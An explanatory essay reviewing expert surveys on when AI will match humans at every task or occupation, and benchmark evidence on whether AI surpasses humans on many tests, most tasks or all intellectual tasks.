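AI Impacts, a research project, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading machine learning conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence". It defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when they expect full automation of labour, the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what is technically possible and assume that scientific work continues without major disruption.

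| Survey | Even chance of every task | Even chance of every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2022 survey took place that summer, after GPT-3, Codex, PaLM and DALL-E 2. Its forecast for when machines could do every task was only one year earlier than in 2016. The large change came in 2023, after researchers had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. So most of the specialists who watched the progress of 2020 to 2022 did not conclude from it that human-level AI would come much sooner. Some may have been slow to react, but the survey does not support the idea that the progress obviously implied this.

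The dates deserve little trust. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks, yet the 2023 answers for the two are 69 years apart. Researchers evidently respond to the wording as much as to the underlying question. It is hard to agree even on when a much narrower event has happened. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades 32 specific milestones from an expert survey and calls the grading hard and subjective.

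The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different definition, asking its panel to forecast when AI will be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that this had happened. If it happens by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are later than many people at AI companies expect, but the definition is also very demanding. A system that surpassed every accountant, programmer and lawyer would not meet it if a fifth of professional historians did better work.

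### Many tests, most tasks or all tasks

"Machines will surpass humans at intellectual tasks" can mean three things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

Anyone who concluded in 2022 that machines would surpass humans on many more intellectual tests was right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, people with doctorates in the relevant subject scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%, according to Margondai and colleagues. Models were ahead of the experts within about a year. In 2025 a Google system earned a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, within the time limit for human contestants. The problems were new, so contamination can't explain the result. In September 2026 Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated.

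Whether machines will surpass humans at most intellectual tasks is harder to judge, partly because nobody has a list of all such tasks or an agreed way to weight them. OpenAI's GDPval comes closer than most tests to measuring this. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and graded the results without knowing who had produced them. The best model of 2025 did at least as well as the human expert on just under half the tasks. Scores had roughly tripled in one generation of models, so newer ones may well have passed half. But OpenAI both created the test and sells the models, and each task came with clear instructions, whereas at work the hard part can be finding out what the task is.

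Some comparisons also handicap the humans. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80–85.5% of difficult published medical cases, while doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists who could not look anything up or ask a colleague. The system was very good at these cases, but the result doesn't show that it was four times better than ordinary medical practice.

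AI agents do less well when the work is long or hard to check. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company from 2024, the best agents completed about 30% of 175 realistic office tasks on their own. Agents also fully complete few of the longer computer tasks in the newer OSWorld 2.0. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are a tiny sample, and these researchers may have favoured their own approach, but the study tests research ability more directly than another set of mathematics problems would.

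How easily someone can check the work seems to explain much of this pattern. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts if a program can tell which ones succeeded. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% chance of completing some software projects that would take a person years or even decades, provided they are easy to check and need few new ideas. If the prediction comes true, a machine could complete such a project and still be worse than a good researcher at deciding what to study.

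Whether AI has surpassed people at most intellectual tasks depends on what we count as a task. It probably has, or is close, on short tasks with clear instructions, but nobody has yet shown that it has on whole jobs that involve long projects and judgement about what to do. Results from 2020 to 2022 could not have settled the question, because hardly any tests from those years covered that kind of work.

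The claim that machines will surpass humans at **all intellectual tasks** is much stronger, and a single lasting exception would refute it. No benchmark can establish it, because a benchmark covers only the tasks someone thought to include. Chollet proposed a practical standard when ARC Prize reported the o3 result. He wrote that we will know general AI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. People have kept finding such tasks so far, but the tasks don't stay hard for as long. The first version of ARC-AGI remained hard for AI for five years, and the third for about six months.
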